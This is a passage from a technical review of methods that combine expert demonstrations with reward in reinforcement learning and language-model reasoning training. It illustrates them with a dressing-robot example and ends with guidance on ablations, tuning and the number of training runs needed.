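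Simply adding the labels to the learner's own data can greatly slow learning. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, two actions differ by $\Delta/2$ in cost, and the labels favour the wrong one by the same amount. If the UCB method starts with around $1/\Delta^3$ labelled examples, it doesn't try the better action for on the order of $e^{1/\Delta}$ rounds. With $\Delta=0.1$ and constants set to 1, this means 1,000 misleading examples delay the better action by about 22,000 rounds.

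Their method is ARROW-CB, which came up earlier because it needs no bias bound. In each round, it does the following:

1. For each candidate weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, it trains a policy to minimise $\lambda$ times the total cost on its own data plus $1-\lambda$ times the total cost on the labelled examples.
2. It selects the weight whose policies have had the lowest estimated cost so far, judged only on the learner's own data.
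3. It usually acts on the policies trained with that weight, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks an action at random.

To estimate the cost of a policy it didn't follow, the learner divides each observed cost by the probability with which it chose that action. The cost of an action it had a 10% chance of choosing therefore counts ten times, which makes up for the cases where it chose something else.

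Because one of the candidates is $\lambda=1$, which ignores the labels, ARROW-CB is never much worse than learning without them. Its average regret over $n$ rounds is at most of order

$$\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\log(n|\Pi||\Lambda|/\delta)}{n\varepsilon}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies and $|\Lambda|$ the number of candidate weights. Trying more weights adds only a logarithmic term. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting $\varepsilon$ to about $n^{-2/3}$ for a total regret of order $n^{2/3}$, but by this formula the right choice is $n^{-1/3}$. With 10,000 patients, the robot would try a random hold on about 5% of them.

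When the labels are correct, one labelled example can be worth 160 rounds of the learner's own experience, with two actions and $\varepsilon=0.0125$. In tests on 524 classification datasets, ARROW-CB with eight candidate weights had the best overall results. It beat every other method when a quarter of the labels were systematically wrong. When all of them were wrong, it did slightly worse than the best method, which ignored the labels from the start, because ARROW-CB had to learn to ignore them.

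Zhang and colleagues assume that each context is equally common in both sources and that only the costs differ. The protection against bad labels should still hold if the distribution of contexts shifts, because the policy with $\lambda=1$ and the comparison between weights use only new data. The bigger obstacle for the dressing robot is that its recordings don't include the context. The method also makes only one choice per episode, whereas dressing requires many.

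### Comparing with a learner that ignores the teacher

For tasks with many steps, Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *TGRL*, train two policies side by side. The main policy learns from reward and from a teacher, which it can ask for the right action in any state it reaches. The auxiliary policy learns from reward alone. The weight on the teacher's advice is $\alpha/(1+\lambda)$, and after each round the learner updates $\lambda$ by the rule

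$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\lambda_{\text{old}}-\mu\big[J(\pi_{\text{main}})-J(\pi_{\text{aux}})\big],$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected reward, $\mu$ is the step size and $\lambda$ can't fall below zero. Suppose $\alpha$, $\mu$ and $\lambda$ are all 1, so the weight is 0.5. If the main policy succeeds 60% of the time and the auxiliary policy 40%, the weight rises to 0.56. If the results are the other way round, it falls to 0.45. The paper's pseudocode has a plus sign in place of the minus, which would reduce the weight whenever the teacher helped.

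One of their tests shows why a robot may need to depart from an excellent teacher. In a maze, the teacher can see which of two doors hides the goal, but the student can't. Pressing a button reveals the correct door, but the teacher never presses it because it doesn't need to. A student that only imitates the teacher doesn't press it either, so it reaches the goal only half the time. Similarly, the dressing robot might have to feel whether an arm is stiff before choosing a hold, although the caregiver could see this immediately.

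In the hardest test, a simulated robot hand had to turn a pen using only touch, while the teacher had access to the pen's position.

| Learner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reward only | 47% |
| Imitation only | 54% |
| TGRL | 73% |
| Teacher | 78% |

TGRL put a high weight on the teacher at first and lowered it later, and it did better than every fixed weight the researchers tried. Its student can also outperform a weak teacher. In one maze, the teacher reached the goal in only 40% of attempts, but the student learned to reach it every time. In a harder maze, where learning from reward alone never succeeded, the student succeeded in 65% of attempts after learning from a teacher that succeeded in 40%.

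Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, when rewards and penalties are bounded, adjusting $\lambda$ solves their problem, which requires the main policy to do at least as well as the auxiliary one. The result covers the solution but not the intermediate policies, and they warn that the student may temporarily do worse than the teacher if it has to change its behaviour substantially.

The auxiliary policy isn't a true reward-only baseline either, because it benefits indirectly from the teacher. Each policy makes half of the attempts, and both learn from all of them. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this sharing was necessary for good results. If neither policy ever succeeds, the difference between them is zero and the weight doesn't change.

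A single weight can also hide harm to a minority. If the teacher's advice raises success by 20 percentage points for 70% of patients and lowers it by 30 points for the rest, the average gain is 5 points, so the weight rises. Shenfeld and colleagues leave state-dependent weights to future work. The teacher must also be available throughout training. If only recordings remain, the makers could train a policy to imitate the caregiver and use it as the teacher, but its advice would be least reliable in states the caregiver never reached.

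*Demonstration-Guided Continual Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments* (Yang, Schukat and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only recordings as demonstrations and also measures their usefulness. A robot is given a collection of recorded action sequences and a series of tasks whose dynamics or rewards change. For each new task, the robot selects the sequence that earns the most reward on that task. It begins each episode by repeating the first $h$ actions of that sequence and then follows its own policy. It reduces $h$ after every round until it no longer needs the recording, and adds any better sequence it discovers to the collection.

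In simulated navigation and walking tasks, this method performed better on average and trained faster than other methods for changing environments. Because the robot first measures each recording's reward in the new environment, it can discard those that no longer work. But it has to test every recording before it starts learning. It also repeats the recorded actions without observing its surroundings, which is risky in dressing because the next patient's arm may be in a different position.

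### Correcting for changed dynamics with classifiers

*Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced DARC (domain adaptation with rewards from classifiers), which depends least on the source environment matching deployment. The robot practises mainly in the source environment, which may be a simulator, and occasionally in deployment. DARC changes the reward in the source environment to discourage actions whose results would be different in deployment. It doesn't use expert demonstrations, but the same correction can apply to recorded transitions.

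*A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out the reasoning behind it. The robot should behave in the source so that its trajectories resemble high-reward trajectories in deployment. Minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two adds a correction to the reward for each transition:

$$\Delta r=\log P_o(s'\mid s,a)-\log P_s(s'\mid s,a),$$

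where $P_s$ gives the transition probabilities in the source. The robot doesn't know these probabilities, so DARC trains two classifiers to guess which environment a transition came from. One sees the state, action and next state, and the other only the state and action. The difference between their log-odds equals $\Delta r$, because subtracting the second removes any difference in how often the robot visited that state and took that action.

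Suppose again that the caregiver's pull leaves the sleeve free 90% of the time in the source and 60% in deployment. The correction is $\log(0.6/0.9)=-0.41$ when the sleeve stays free and $\log(0.4/0.1)=1.39$ when it snags. It averages −0.23 per pull in the source, so the pull is worth 0.67 instead of 0.9, ignoring a bonus DARC gives for varied actions. The robot correctly prefers the gentler pull, which is worth 0.7.

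DARC penalises any change in an action's results, including improvements. If the pull has instead improved from 60% in the source to 90% in deployment, the average correction is −0.31, which lowers the pull's value in the source from 0.6 to 0.29. The robot again chooses the gentler pull and gives up 0.2 per patient.

The classifiers can also treat a context shift as a dynamics shift. In the earlier example, the caregiver's first pull snagged more often in one clinic only because more of its patients had tremor. Classifiers whose inputs omit the impairment would lead the robot to avoid this pull.

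Even when DARC works as intended, its policy may do badly in deployment. *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation* (2024) points out that DARC's trajectories resemble the best deployment trajectories only while the policy runs in the source. The same policy usually performs worse in deployment because the dynamics are different. The paper's method, DARAIL, therefore uses DARC's runs in the source as demonstrations. A new policy learns in deployment to pass through similar states, but can choose different actions to reach them.

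The robot could also use the classifiers to correct the replay buffer, weighting each recorded transition by $e^{\Delta r}$ instead of adding $\Delta r$ to the reward. In the example with stickier gowns, recorded successes with the caregiver's pull would count 0.67 times and recorded snags four times, which would give the correct estimated success rate of 60%. But the robot needs enough deployment data to train the classifiers, and a rare outcome with a large weight makes the estimate noisy.

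Recent work suggests that detecting a shift is easier than adapting to it. In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) trained a simulated walker to act from images and then made its torso three or five times as heavy. Signals inside the networks could show that something had changed, but not which action would be better. Zhao tried retraining the whole controller, penalising unfamiliar plans and adding one general correction, but each either failed to improve the walking or made the walker worse at its original task.

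Zhao had more success leaving the original controller unchanged and training a small additional network for each kind of shift. This network learns to correct the controller's actions by comparing better and worse attempts in the changed environment. It improved the walker's reward significantly at both weights, in two separate sets of 30 test runs, without harming performance at the normal weight. The largest gains came in the worst episodes. An earlier version, which compared attempts of more similar quality, showed no consistent improvement.

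The original controller came from a single training run. The system couldn't reliably tell the shifts apart, so part of the selection remained manual. Zhao's method uses no expert demonstrations. These experiments took place entirely in simulation, as did the tests by Yang and colleagues and by Yoon and Seo.

### Requirements and guarantees

| Method | What it needs | What it promises | How a shift can mislead it |
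|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Q-learning | Recorded rewards, unchanged dynamics and recordings that cover a good policy | A near-optimal policy from a number of samples that grows as $C^2/\epsilon^2$ | It plans for a mixture of the old and new environments |
| RLPD | Recorded rewards and unchanged dynamics | No guarantee | Half of every batch stays wrong |
| DAPG | A schedule for reducing the weight | No guarantee, but the influence of the demonstrations fades | It follows bad demonstrations most closely at the start |
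| Ratio rule | Positive average reward and bonus | Equal average contributions from both | The weight can rise as the robot copies the wrong mix |
| ARROW-CB | Labelled examples with contexts, and one choice per episode | Regret not much worse than without the examples | It has to spend some rounds finding out that the labels are wrong |
| TGRL | A teacher to query and an auxiliary policy that can learn | A solution at least as good as the auxiliary policy, if rewards and penalties are bounded | One weight can hide harm to some patients |
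| DARC | A source environment for practice and some deployment data | Behaviour in the source that resembles the best behaviour in deployment | It avoids actions that have improved, and can mistake a new mix of patients for new dynamics |

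## Expert solutions and checked answers in language model training

Language models can also learn from both expert demonstrations and a reward. The demonstrations are worked solutions by a person or a stronger model, and the reward comes from a program that checks the final answer. For a maths problem, the reward might be 1 if the solution ends with the right number and 0 otherwise.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the problem plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the context is the problem, which stays the same until the answer ends. Fine-tuning on worked solutions is behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss.

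Training a language model on expert solutions and checked answers mostly avoids two of the dressing robot's difficulties. Each solution comes with its problem, so the learner has access to what the expert was responding to. Adding a token to a text also has the same result whoever adds it, so the dynamics don't shift unless the task uses outside tools that can change.

Most of the experiments below use the same maths problems for the demonstrations and the reward, then also test the model on other subjects. This change of subject is another shift, and reward can't correct it because the model is never rewarded on the new questions.

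The solver may also have had information or tools that the learner lacks. Someone with a computer algebra system can write down the factors of a large polynomial without showing how to find them. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) analyses a teacher that is a copy of the learner with a correct solution in its prompt. The teacher's next-token probabilities depend on that solution, so they are poor targets for a learner that can't see it.

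Experts write things that the learner would hardly ever write, and reward alone seldom teaches it to write them. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined the points in a text where reward training had changed a model's next-token probabilities the most. With one training method, only about 5% of the tokens that became most likely at these points had a probability below 1% before training, and with another method almost none did.

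### How LUFFY mixes expert and own answers

Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, introduced LUFFY, which adds expert solutions to the learner's own attempts. It builds on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a standard method that compares several answers to the same problem. LUFFY does the following for each problem:

1. The learner writes seven answers. An expert solution from the stronger model DeepSeek-R1 completes a group of eight.
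2. Each answer gets a reward of 0 or 1. The expert's reward is always 1, because the researchers removed incorrect solutions beforehand.
3. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. GRPO normally also divides by the standard deviation, but Yan and colleagues left this out of their experiments.
4. The learner raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. An importance ratio sets the weight of each token.

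The advantages depend on how many of the learner's own answers are right:

| Own answers that are right | Average reward | Advantage of each right answer, including the expert's | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 0.125 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 of 7 | 0.375 | 0.625 | −0.375 |
| 6 of 7 | 0.875 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | 0 | none |

Including an expert solution in the group gives the learner something to imitate when all of its own answers are wrong. Otherwise, every advantage would be zero and the learner would learn nothing from the group. As the learner gets better at a problem, the expert solution's advantage shrinks to zero, so imitation fades according to the learner's progress on each problem instead of on a fixed schedule.

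The expert's solution always has the same advantage as the learner's own correct answers, but it can still outweigh them if it is longer. For example, if the learner has two correct answers of 1,000 tokens each and the expert's solution has 4,000 tokens, the expert's solution makes up two thirds of the tokens with a positive advantage.

### Why rare steps need more weight

For the learner's own answers, the importance ratio is a token's current probability divided by its probability when the learner wrote the answer. If an update raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.55, the ratio is 1.1. For expert tokens, the denominator should be the expert's probability, but this is usually unavailable, and the expert may split text into tokens differently from the learner. Yan and colleagues therefore set the denominator to 1, which makes the ratio equal to the learner's current probability $\pi$ for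 the token.

This gives very little weight to the steps the learner most needs to learn. Suppose a geometry solution depends on reflecting a point across a line, and the learner gives the first token of that step a probability of 1%. That token gets a ratio of 0.01, while a routine token with a probability of 90% gets 0.9. Yan and colleagues found that the learner mainly reinforced expert tokens it already considered likely, and its answers quickly became less varied.

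LUFFY therefore replaces the ratio with

$$f(\pi)=\frac{\pi}{\pi+0.1}.$$

The next table shows how strongly one update raises an expert token's logit, the score from which the model computes the token's probability. The values for the two mixed methods still need to be multiplied by the advantage.

| Learner's probability of the token | Fine-tuning | Mixing without reshaping | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
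| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

Without reshaping, the routine token gets nine times as strong a push as the reflection step, and reshaping reverses that ratio. But even with reshaping, a token with a probability of 0.001 gets only about 1% of the push it would get in fine-tuning.

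In experiments on six maths benchmarks, reward training alone averaged 45.5%. Mixing in expert solutions lowered the average to 44.4% without reshaping but raised it to 47.8% with reshaping. Also removing GRPO's usual limit on how much one update can change the probabilities of the learner's own tokens raised the average to 50.1%.

The formula doesn't distinguish a rare, useful step from a rare habit of wording, because every token in a solution has the same advantage. LUFFY's answers to new problems scored 44.8 on a 0 to 100 scale of similarity to DeepSeek-R1's answers, compared with 57.5 after fine-tuning and 8.8 after reward training alone. LUFFY therefore still copies much of the expert's wording.

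### What the convergence theorem covers

Let $J(\theta)$ be the training objective for a model with parameters $\theta$. Theorem 1 of Yan and colleagues states that after $K$ updates with a suitable step size,

$$\min_{0\le k<K}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla J(\theta_k)\|^2\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\,(J^*-J_0)\,L\,\bar w}{K\,\underline w}}.$$

$J_0$ and $J^*$ are the initial and best possible values of the objective. The theorem assumes that the gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$, that no single example's gradient is larger than $\sigma$, and that every importance ratio lies between $\underline w>0$ and $\bar w$.

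The theorem guarantees only that the gradient becomes small at some point during training. The gradient is also small for a model that has learned nothing. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, small changes to its parameters hardly affect its average reward, so the gradient is already close to zero.

The proof also has a gap, because it treats the importance ratio as the same for every example in an update. Suppose two equally common examples have gradients of 3 and −1, so the true average is 1. If their ratios are 0.1 and 1, the weighted average is −0.35, and the typical update goes in the wrong direction.

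Exact ratios would solve this if the expert had some chance of giving every answer the learner might give. But the exact ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the expert's probabilities are close to 1 and the learner's average 0.9, the product for 1,000 tokens is about $10^{-46}$, so the expert's solution would have practically no influence.

Yan and colleagues write that setting the expert's probability to 1 preserves the guarantee, but the ratio then has no useful lower limit. A single expert token with a probability of one in a million makes the bound 1,000 times as large as it would be if all ratios were 1. The theorem also leaves out the reshaping.

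The theorem doesn't cover an unknown shift either, because it concerns the training problems and has no term for how new problems differ from them. It also doesn't guarantee an optimal policy, or any advantage over the reward-only baseline during or after training.

### Giving the learner part of a solution

The main alternative is to give the learner the beginning of an expert solution and let it write the rest. Suppose a problem needs five steps and the learner has a 10% chance of finding each, so it solves the whole problem about once in 100,000 attempts. Given the first four steps, it succeeds 10% of the time and has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts. Once it has mastered the last step, it can practise with only three steps given, then two, and so on until it needs none.

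In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) call their version PrefixRL. The learner trains on the original problems and on the same problems with part of a correct solution included. It never trains to reproduce the included part, so expert tokens to which it assigns very low probability can't destabilise the updates.

They prove that adding these easier versions doesn't change which policies are optimal for the original problems. The proof assumes that every given solution is correct and that some optimal policy in the learner's class would write exactly those solutions. They also prove that the final policy's shortfall is at most of order

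$$\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_0)}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(T|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the learner's starting policy, $\mu$ is a policy that generates the given solutions, $T$ is the number of updates, $N$ is the number of completions per update, $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate value functions, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. This result is stronger than LUFFY's because it bounds the lost reward and includes the difference between the solver and the learner.

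The difference may be larger than it looks. According to Setlur and colleagues, if the learner found the solutions itself in at most $R$ attempts, the divergence is of order $\log R$, or about 7 for 1,000 attempts. But the theorem assumes that $\mu$ writes each recorded solution with certainty, so the divergence depends on how likely the learner is to write that exact text. For a 5,000-token solution with a typical per-token probability of 0.9, the divergence is about 527, so the bound requires about 76 times as many updates.

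The assumption about the learner's class fails if the solver had tools the learner lacks. For example, the solution might begin with the result of a long computer search, which the learner can build on but could never have found. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how much correct answers rely on a hint, and proves that lower reliance implies better transfer to problems without the hint.

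In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested how this transfer happens by giving the learner the beginnings of human solutions. In one version, they told the learner not to repeat or refer to the part it was given. It then solved more problems when given a beginning, but fewer without one. They conclude that going back over the given steps helps the learner connect them to the original problem.

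In their PrefixRL experiments, Setlur and colleagues used 1,000 problems that the starting Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts. With equal computing power, including the power used to find the solutions, PrefixRL solved 45 percentage points more of these problems than fine-tuning followed by reward training. With a Qwen model, the difference was 30 points. On the 2025 AIME, a maths competition, the Llama model's accuracy rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. Solutions from Qwen helped Llama about as much as Llama's own solutions did.

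POPE also improved results on competition problems. Its accuracy reached up to 58%, compared with 48% for the starting model.

### Comparisons on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Yan and colleagues reported that LUFFY beat fine-tuning, reward training and the two in sequence. But Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that software errors had weakened the fine-tuned models in this and several later studies. In the more serious error, the program split each batch of examples into parts but used only the first to update the model. Fixing this error raised the average score of fine-tuning from 48.3 to 53.4, and fixing a second error raised the score to 54.0.

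The following results are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on about 46,000 maths problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The familiar tasks are six maths benchmarks, and the unfamiliar ones are ARC-Challenge, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge.

| Training | Source | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yan and colleagues | 19.0 | 15.4 |
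| Reward only | Yan and colleagues | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Fine-tuning only | Yan and colleagues | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Fine-tuning, then reward | Yan and colleagues | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | Yan and colleagues | 50.1 | 57.8 |
| Fine-tuning only, corrected | Limozin and colleagues | 52.2 | 52.4 |
| Fine-tuning, then reward, corrected | Limozin and colleagues | 57.0 | 59.9 |

With the errors fixed, fine-tuning alone beat LUFFY on maths, and adding reward training afterwards widened the gap. Limozin and colleagues tried to reproduce LUFFY and got 46.3 on maths and 58.0 on the unfamiliar tasks. Of the five mixed methods they considered, SRFT, which applies both kinds of training to each batch, was the best on maths, with a published score of 53.2. Its published score on the unfamiliar tasks was 62.5, higher than the corrected sequence's score, but they did not rerun SRFT.

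With 50 steps of reward training instead of 500, the sequence scored 55.6 on maths and used about 55% of LUFFY's computation.

The difference was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which had seen less maths in its original training. On five maths benchmarks, the corrected sequence averaged 43.7, while the best mixed method averaged 21.5 and LUFFY 14.4. The fine-tuned model was already getting about 60% of the reward when reward training began. The mixed methods that Limozin and colleagues ran began near zero and never passed 30%.

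Expert solutions helped much less on unfamiliar tasks. Compared with reward training alone, the corrected sequence scored 11.5 points higher on maths but only 2.6 points higher on the other subjects. These differences are approximate because they combine results from two research groups. Some of the improvement on unfamiliar tasks may also come from learning the answer format, since the untrained model scored 11.1% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing among the four options would give about 25%.

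A mixed method can also fail badly on unfamiliar tasks while doing well on familiar ones. In *MOER*, Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B with LUFFY. The trained model scored 41.5 on maths and 60.7 on MMLU-Pro, but only 2.7 on ARC-Challenge and 1.0 on GPQA-Diamond. Scores this far below guessing suggest a problem with how the model gave its answers, rather than a loss of knowledge.

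Zhong and colleagues' method, MOER, gives the learner part of an expert solution and substitutes the full solution if the learner's attempt fails. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 49.1 on maths and 59.0 on unfamiliar tasks. They report that MOER beats fine-tuning followed by reward training, but their scores for that sequence are identical to the uncorrected ones from 2025. The corrected sequence has higher averages than MOER on both maths and unfamiliar tasks.

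### Why the findings conflict

Setlur and colleagues found that partial solutions beat fine-tuning followed by reward training, while Limozin and colleagues found that this sequence beat every mixed method on maths. Neither group tested the other's strongest method under the same conditions, which differed greatly between the two studies. Limozin and colleagues had tens of thousands of solutions from a much stronger model, and their learners were weak at maths. Setlur and colleagues mostly used 1,000 problems with one solution each, which the learner had found itself, and their learners already wrote long chains of reasoning.

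Fine-tuning can teach a model a lot in the first case, but in the second it can make the model memorise a few solutions and stop exploring. Qu and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned a model on human solutions and then ran ordinary reward training, which is the usual alternative to POPE. When they stopped the fine-tuning early to avoid this, the model could no longer write reliably in either its own style or the human one.

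Results also depend on how a method uses partial solutions. When Zhong and colleagues reran two earlier methods of this kind, Prefix-RFT scored 44.3 on maths, below reward training alone, and TRAPO collapsed to 2.0. TRAPO can include up to four answers with expert help in a group of eight. If those four succeed and the four unaided ones fail, the unaided answers get a negative advantage only because they had no help. PrefixRL avoids this by comparing answers only with others that received the same help.

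Studies also disagree about how well fine-tuning alone works on unfamiliar tasks. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), a model fine-tuned on 100,000 correct proofs scored 97.3% on new problems from the same logic task, compared with 90.3% for one trained with reward, but only reward training carried over to other tasks. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) found almost no difference on general reasoning, where Qwen3-8B-Base scored 42.6 after fine-tuning and 42.5 after reward training.

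The training data probably explain much of this. The proofs all came from one artificial task, while the second study used a mixed dataset and generated as many answers for fine-tuning as for reward training. Fine-tuning also scored higher on answers from the reward-trained model (42.1) than on answers from the larger Qwen3-14B (39.7).

The subject and difficulty of the problems can also change which method does better. *DeReason* (2026) trained models with both methods on the same problems, including general science, and fine-tuning pulled ahead as the amount of data grew. It recommends fine-tuning on the easier problems and keeping the hard ones for reward training. However, the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites work on models that also process images, in which fine-tuning impaired later reward training and several combinations of the two did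 worse than reward training alone.

Many expert texts don't include the reasoning behind the answer. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) compared fine-tuning on a mixture that included such texts against rewarding the model for reasoning its way to the next passage. After further training on checked answers, the fine-tuned models averaged 67.4 on six maths benchmarks, versus 64.2 for the best alternative. They also did better on three broader benchmarks.

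A mixed method might still help after proper fine-tuning. Limozin and colleagues note that none of the papers they examined tried this, because those papers presented mixing as a replacement for the two-stage sequence.

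## Testing whether the demonstrations helped

Two software errors in the baseline reversed the ranking of LUFFY and ordinary fine-tuning. The makers of the dressing robot could also be misled, because a robot that learned well with recordings might have learned equally well without them. To find out, they need to train it many times both with and without the recordings. In practice this requires a simulator, which also lets them control the mix of patients.

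### The comparisons

| Version of the learner | What to learn from comparing it with the full method |
|---|---|
| Reward only | Whether the recordings help at all |
| Imitation only | Whether the reward is necessary |
| Reward and unweighted recordings | Whether reweighting helps |
| Full method, with recordings from a deliberately wrong mix of patients | Whether reweighting protects against a shift |

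A method that uses recordings often differs from the baseline in other ways, such as an extra network or more updates per step. A useful control is to train the same method on scrambled recordings, in which the caregiver's actions are paired with the wrong states. If it still beats the baseline, those other differences explain at least part of the gain.

*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) found a misleading gap of this kind. In a small grid world, an agent with memory succeeded 25 percentage points more often than one without. When a memory-free agent of the same size received the current time step as an input, the gap on new maps was only 3.3 points, so most of the apparent benefit of memory had come from knowing how much time was left.

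All versions should get the same number of interactions with the deployment environment. That number should include any practice before the robot starts to receive reward, since distribution matching also requires the robot to act.

The methods being compared also need equal tuning. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for learning under safety limits, three methods scored between 25 and 34 on a block-pushing task. Lowering one PPO setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised their scores to about 81, putting them ahead of a method that had been beating them. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), Omi, Bae and colleagues trained about 200 policies for most combinations of method and dataset. Tuning often changed the ranking of the methods, and it made behaviour cloning much more competitive than it had been on earlier leaderboards.

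The versions with recordings have an extra setting, the weight $\lambda$. If the makers try ten values of $\lambda$ with each of ten learning rates, the baseline should also get 100 trials. They should keep the same $\lambda$ for every mix of patients they test, because choosing the best value for each mix would use information about the shift that they won't have in deployment. The final comparison needs new training runs and simulated patients that weren't used for tuning.

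### Varying the shift

The makers can keep the deployment patients the same and change the caregiver's patients in steps, from the deployment mix to its reverse. If 70% of deployment patients have $x_1$, the share of the caregiver's patients with $x_1$ could be 70%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%. The deployment mix has to be uneven, because reversing an even mix changes nothing.

With no shift, the versions that use demonstrations should learn faster than the baseline. If they don't, something other than the shift is the problem, and reweighting won't fix it. As the shift grows, the unweighted version should get worse, while the reweighted one should not get much worse. If the unweighted version doesn't get worse, the shift has little effect on this task, and the test can't show whether reweighting works.

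The reversed mix isn't always the hardest, so it helps to add a few mixes in which one impairment dominates. A mix that omits an impairment violates the support condition and belongs in a separate test.

This sweep supports claims about changes in the mix of patients but not about other shifts. Wibowo and colleagues compare results from RL-ViGen, a benchmark for agents that act from images. On tasks with a simulated hand, a method called PIE-G lost about 30% of its score under severe colour changes and 81% under severe changes in camera view. Another method, SGQN, lost 64% under the colour changes and 43% under the camera changes. Which method appeared more robust therefore depended on which shift was tested.

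Their protocol requires researchers to specify what changes, when and by how much, and to include a condition without a shift. They leave learning from fixed datasets to future work, so the makers have to add their own sweep over the caregiver's patients.

If conditions may change again after deployment, the makers should also measure how far performance drops, how long it takes to recover and its final level. In a grid world, Wibowo and colleagues tested DQN, a standard method that learns action values. It averaged 87% success but ended at 77% after a change in the numerical precision of its policy, whereas it averaged 80% but ended at 91% after obstacles began to move. The average over the whole period would therefore be a poor guide to how well the agent performs afterwards.

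### Results for each kind of patient

An average over patients can hide a group for whom the recordings do harm. Suppose the deployment mix is the one from the assistive-care experiments, and the robot has these success rates:

| Impairment | Share of patients | Reward only | With recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited movement | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Weakness | 30% | 60% | 75% |
| Tremor | 20% | 60% | 25% |
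| None | 10% | 60% | 80% |
| Average | | 60% | 67.5% |

The recordings raise the average success rate by 7.5 percentage points but lower the rate for patients with tremor by 35 percentage points. The makers can also use the success rates for each group to predict the average at another clinic. If 60% of its patients had tremor and the other groups were half as common as here, the robot with recordings would succeed 46% of the time, compared with 60% for the baseline.

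Testing equal numbers of patients from each group is better than sampling from the deployment mix, which would include few patients from the rarer groups. The makers can then weight each group's results by its share of the clinic's patients.

Averages over training runs can also hide failures. Omi and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores. This makes the result less sensitive to outliers, including important ones such as a robot that never learns to dress anyone. If 4 of 20 trained robots always fail and the rest succeed 80% of the time, the interquartile mean is 80% and the ordinary mean is 64%. I would report the number of failed runs alongside either mean.

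### How many training runs are enough

Two training runs of the same method give different results, because the network's initial weights and the robot's experience are partly random. Researchers control this randomness with a number called a seed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm with ten seeds and split the runs into two groups of five. A standard test found a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.0016), although only the seeds differed. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) also found a significant difference when it compared an algorithm with itself, using five runs on each side.

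*What Broke & Why* (2026), which deals with reinforcement learning for language models, calculates the number of runs per version from the usual formula for comparing two averages:

$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the gain to detect. The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and depend on the accepted error rates. With a 5% chance of a false alarm ($\alpha$) and an 80% chance of detecting a real gain ($1-\beta$), the formula becomes $n\approx15.7\,(\sigma/\Delta)^2$. Detecting a gain half as large therefore takes four times as many runs.

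Reveron-Fonseca trained each of two agents 30 times. Their standard deviations between runs were 10% and 14% of their average success rates. In *CRAX*, the typical 95% confidence interval with five runs extended 22% of the mean in either direction, which implies a standard deviation of about 18%. A spread of 15% is therefore realistic, and detecting a 10% gain then takes $15.7\times1.5^2\approx35.3$ runs, or 36 of each version after rounding up. The common five runs would usually miss it:

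| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per version to detect a 10% gain | Chance of detecting it with five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the mean | 16 | 29% |
| 15% | 36 | 16% |
| 20% | 63 | 11% |
| 30% | 142 | 8% |

With five runs per version and a spread of 15%, a measured gain has to reach about 22% to be significant. If the true gain is 10%, studies that report a significant result will therefore tend to exaggerate it. A non-significant result doesn't show that the recordings are harmless, because the confidence interval would extend 22 percentage points either side of the measured difference. Tennenholtz and colleagues averaged five runs per setting in the assistive-care tasks. If their runs varied this much, they could reliably detect only gains of about 30% or more.

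Testing each of the four impairments separately makes at least one false alarm more likely. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by four, which raises the requirement from 36 runs to 51. The spread within each group may also be larger than the spread of the overall average.

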